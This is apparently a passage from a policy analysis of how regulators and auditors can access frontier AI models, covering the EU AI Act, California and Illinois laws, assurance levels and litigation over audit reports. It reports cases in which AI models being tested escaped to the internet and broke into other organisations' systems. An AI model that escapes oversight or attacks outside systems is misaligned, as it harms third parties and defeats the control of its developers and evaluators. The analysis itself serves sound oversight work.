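Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can start by demanding documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Under Article 92, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must include the reasons for it, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

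The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, spells out what "further appropriate technical means" can include:

- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the evaluator is using the model
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

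A developer therefore can't assume that its weights are off limits. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and few purposes require a copy of the weights. The Commission sets the technical conditions case by case, and the regulation doesn't prevent it from choosing access through an enclave or in a room at the developer's office.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' work, to the extent needed to protect the test's integrity and secrecy. This helps keep the test questions secret, but it also removes records the developer would want if it later suspected the evaluators of a leak. A neutral party could keep a sealed log to protect both sides, but the regulation doesn't provide for this.

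Independent experts can do the work on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing them, the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, though past contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have the most practice at this work, but all three have recent agreements with developers, so the Commission would have to examine their independence most carefully. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to appoint them.

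The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel, a group of outside specialists whose alerts to the AI Office about a model can trigger an evaluation. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the members have signed confidentiality declarations.

### Who gets to read the secrets

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. It exempts cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Officials may request only the data they strictly need to assess the risk, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

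Secrecy is harder to maintain once the Commission opens formal proceedings, because the accused company has a right to see the evidence. Suppose the case against Anthropic relied partly on documents from OpenAI. Anthropic would get redacted copies of the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts could read the full file, if necessary at the Commission's premises, but could not pass the contents on to Anthropic. This closely resembles the review room in an American patent case. However, these lawyers and experts can take a job with the company or a competitor without a cooling-off period. Anyone who does so within three years of the investigation has to report the move and promise to keep the secrets.

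Companies can't make material confidential just by declaring it so. The Commission may ask them to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe each thing they removed. If they don't, it may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the owner a chance to object. The Commission therefore settles the kind of dispute for which Casper and colleagues had named no referee, which is a clear advantage over letting developers decide what to redact.

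The regulation doesn't oblige the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds, so the public may learn very little about an evaluation conducted with full legal powers, possibly less than about METR's voluntary reviews.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Article 92 applies when the Commission decides to intervene. For routine testing, the EU relies on a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they meet the Act's requirements. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, as quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, obliges signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models.

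The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access external evaluators should get. Examples include activations, gradients, logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens), chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. This is much more than a customer's API account offers, but the developer can provide all of it without handing over the weights. In return, the evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

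A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed a full assessment. To count as similarly safe under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. A new flagship model should rarely qualify, since companies build flagships to score higher. But the developer makes the comparison, and a model can become less trustworthy without becoming more capable.

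The Code also defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. This clearly rules out a subsidiary. It is less clear whether the definition rules out an evaluator whose developer has a general veto over publication, as Anthropic had over METR's earlier reviews, because an evaluator can freely reach a conclusion that it isn't allowed to publish.

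Although the Code is about products, it also addresses internal use. It counts a developer's own use of a model as "use", lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, and includes AI models among the possible "insider threats" to a company's secrets. But a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it, so whether internal use is legally covered depends on the Act itself.

### Does the Act cover internal testing?

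That question became urgent in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests dealt with issues such as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These issues overlap with several of the seven questions about internal use.

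On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, and that a fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

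The companies' best defence is probably that the Act doesn't cover research, because it has two relevant exclusions. One is for models that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this wording is still in place after the July amendments. The other is for research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity seems to fit both, because OpenAI never intended to release it and the activity happened during a test.

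*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use and tests them against these exclusions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the law because it stays in-house. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, from the law firm Weil, is more cautious and advises that the Act generally doesn't cover purely internal use, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects people's rights.

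Four points could decide the matter:

1. **"Sole purpose".** A model that runs experiments in the morning and writes code for a commercial product in the afternoon isn't used only for research. The exclusion is therefore much weaker for everyday internal agents than for a model confined to tests.
2. **Real-world testing.** The pre-market exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". An agent that attacks a real company has certainly reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape.
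3. **Location.** A company puts an AI system into service through its own use only if that use is in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco.
4. **Duties attached to other models.** Both companies sell powerful models in Europe, and the Act makes them assess systemic risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. The Commission could argue that a developer whose test agents break into other companies has assessed those risks badly.

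The last point looks like the Commission's most promising route, and Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This route would let the Commission penalise poor risk management, but might not entitle it to examine the unreleased model. Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the unreleased model.

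If the Act does apply, a developer can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, a penalty that no voluntary arrangement has. The threat of a fine makes it much riskier for a developer to leave something out, though it doesn't prove that an account of internal use is complete. The Commission's emergency powers are less suited to internal use. The only interim measure the regulation names is keeping a model off the market, which would make no difference to a model that the developer never planned to sell.

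### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use and so avoids the European argument over that question. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

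The law doesn't give anyone access to models, logs or employees. The office reads what the company chose to include in a summary of its own assessment, which is less than METR gets when it reviews a full risk report. An official who reads only the summary cannot notice a gap like the one METR found between Anthropic's public and private estimates of its research speed-up.

SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues say the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger this duty, because the law's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. An agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company can therefore fall outside SB 53's incident rules, even though SB 53 is the only law discussed here that explicitly covers internal use.

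According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developers must also hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

A compliance audit checks whether the company did what the law requires, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. An auditor could find that a developer had published every required document and still have no opinion on whether its monitors work. The two provisions also don't specify how much the auditor may see. Yearly audits are infrequent for this industry, since Brundage and colleagues expect some findings to go out of date within weeks. The requirement still improves on voluntary audits, because a company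 that dislikes one auditor's findings has to hire another auditor rather than stop being audited.

### Proposals for a federal law

Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from July 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. If it lapses, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

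Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed more detailed rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period would make inside evaluators nearly indispensable, because nobody outside a company can see when its engineers start using a new model. An evaluator with access to internal tools could check. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list checking compliance with this kind of pacing commitment among the future uses of embedded assessments.

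David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit, as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic already hosts METR, so a law requiring evaluators would burden it little and might burden a smaller rival heavily. But a revenue threshold like California's would spare small companies, and a legal duty would also take away Anthropic's freedom to end its arrangement with METR. A better test of the charge is who would choose the evaluators, who would pay them, and who could overrule a redaction. If the developer would do all three, the law would mostly give official approval to what Anthropic does now.

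### Four levels of assurance

A law that requires an "independent audit" without specifying how thorough it must be can be satisfied by a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that classify audits by how much confidence they can support.

| Level | What the auditor can rely on | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much information supplied by the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | Baseline for all frontier AI |
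| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer unchecked company statements; a broader view of the company's risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | Research and early trials |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception by the company | Later trials |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. Testing a checkpoint through an API therefore reaches AAL-1 at most. METR's October terms at Anthropic come closer to AAL-2, because METR can look beyond a single model and check the company's statements against internal records. For the top level, auditors would presumably also need something like compute accounting, since a company can deceive them by using a data centre they don't know about.

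A state could require AAL-2 for the largest developers and raise the level when the methods are ready, without rewriting its law each time. Governments could also require a certain level for the AI they buy, which fits the paper's suggestion that they write audit requirements into procurement.

Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" to check that audits deserve the label. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want rules to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Illinois requires developers to hire their own auditor, which makes these rules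 and this research more urgent.

### When a court wants the auditor's report

The better an audit is, the more a plaintiff's lawyer will want to read it, and there are many plaintiffs. Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over harm from chatbots.

The Capital One case shows how a company can lose control of such a report. In 2019 the bank discovered that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million people in the United States. Its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, the bank refused, citing a rule that protects documents prepared for litigation. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and had not shown that the report would have looked different if it had not expected a lawsuit. It had also given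 copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

An AI developer would probably have an even weaker case for secrecy. Charnock, Williams and colleagues sensibly recommend continuous assessments and regular reports, but these make an audit part of ordinary business, so a court is unlikely to accept that the company commissioned it for a lawsuit.

The proposed safeguards help only up to a point:

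- **Contract terms.** An auditor's promise to ask for confidential treatment doesn't bind the court, which may refuse.
- **Fewer copies.** Auditors can leave their notes on the developer's machines, but a court can order the developer to produce them. They can delete notes they no longer need, but not once they expect a lawsuit over the same events.
- **Confidentiality laws.** Article 78 binds the Commission and its experts. It doesn't stop an American court from ordering a developer to produce its own records.
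- **Safe harbours.** Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. This could keep an auditor from being punished for its work, but wouldn't by itself keep the work out of court.

Under US banking law, a bank that shows privileged documents to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. Congress or a state could go further by passing a similar rule for AI. This would remove one reason to withhold legal advice from a government auditor, but it wouldn't make the auditor's own findings privileged.

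A law that shielded every audit finding would be a mistake, because a company could then hide a known hazard from the courts by having an auditor write it down. A narrower law could protect the auditor's drafts and working notes but leave logs and transcripts open to the courts, which could demand them anyway. Even under the narrower law, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask an executive under oath when the company first learned that its monitors were failing, and the executive might have to give the date of the audit.
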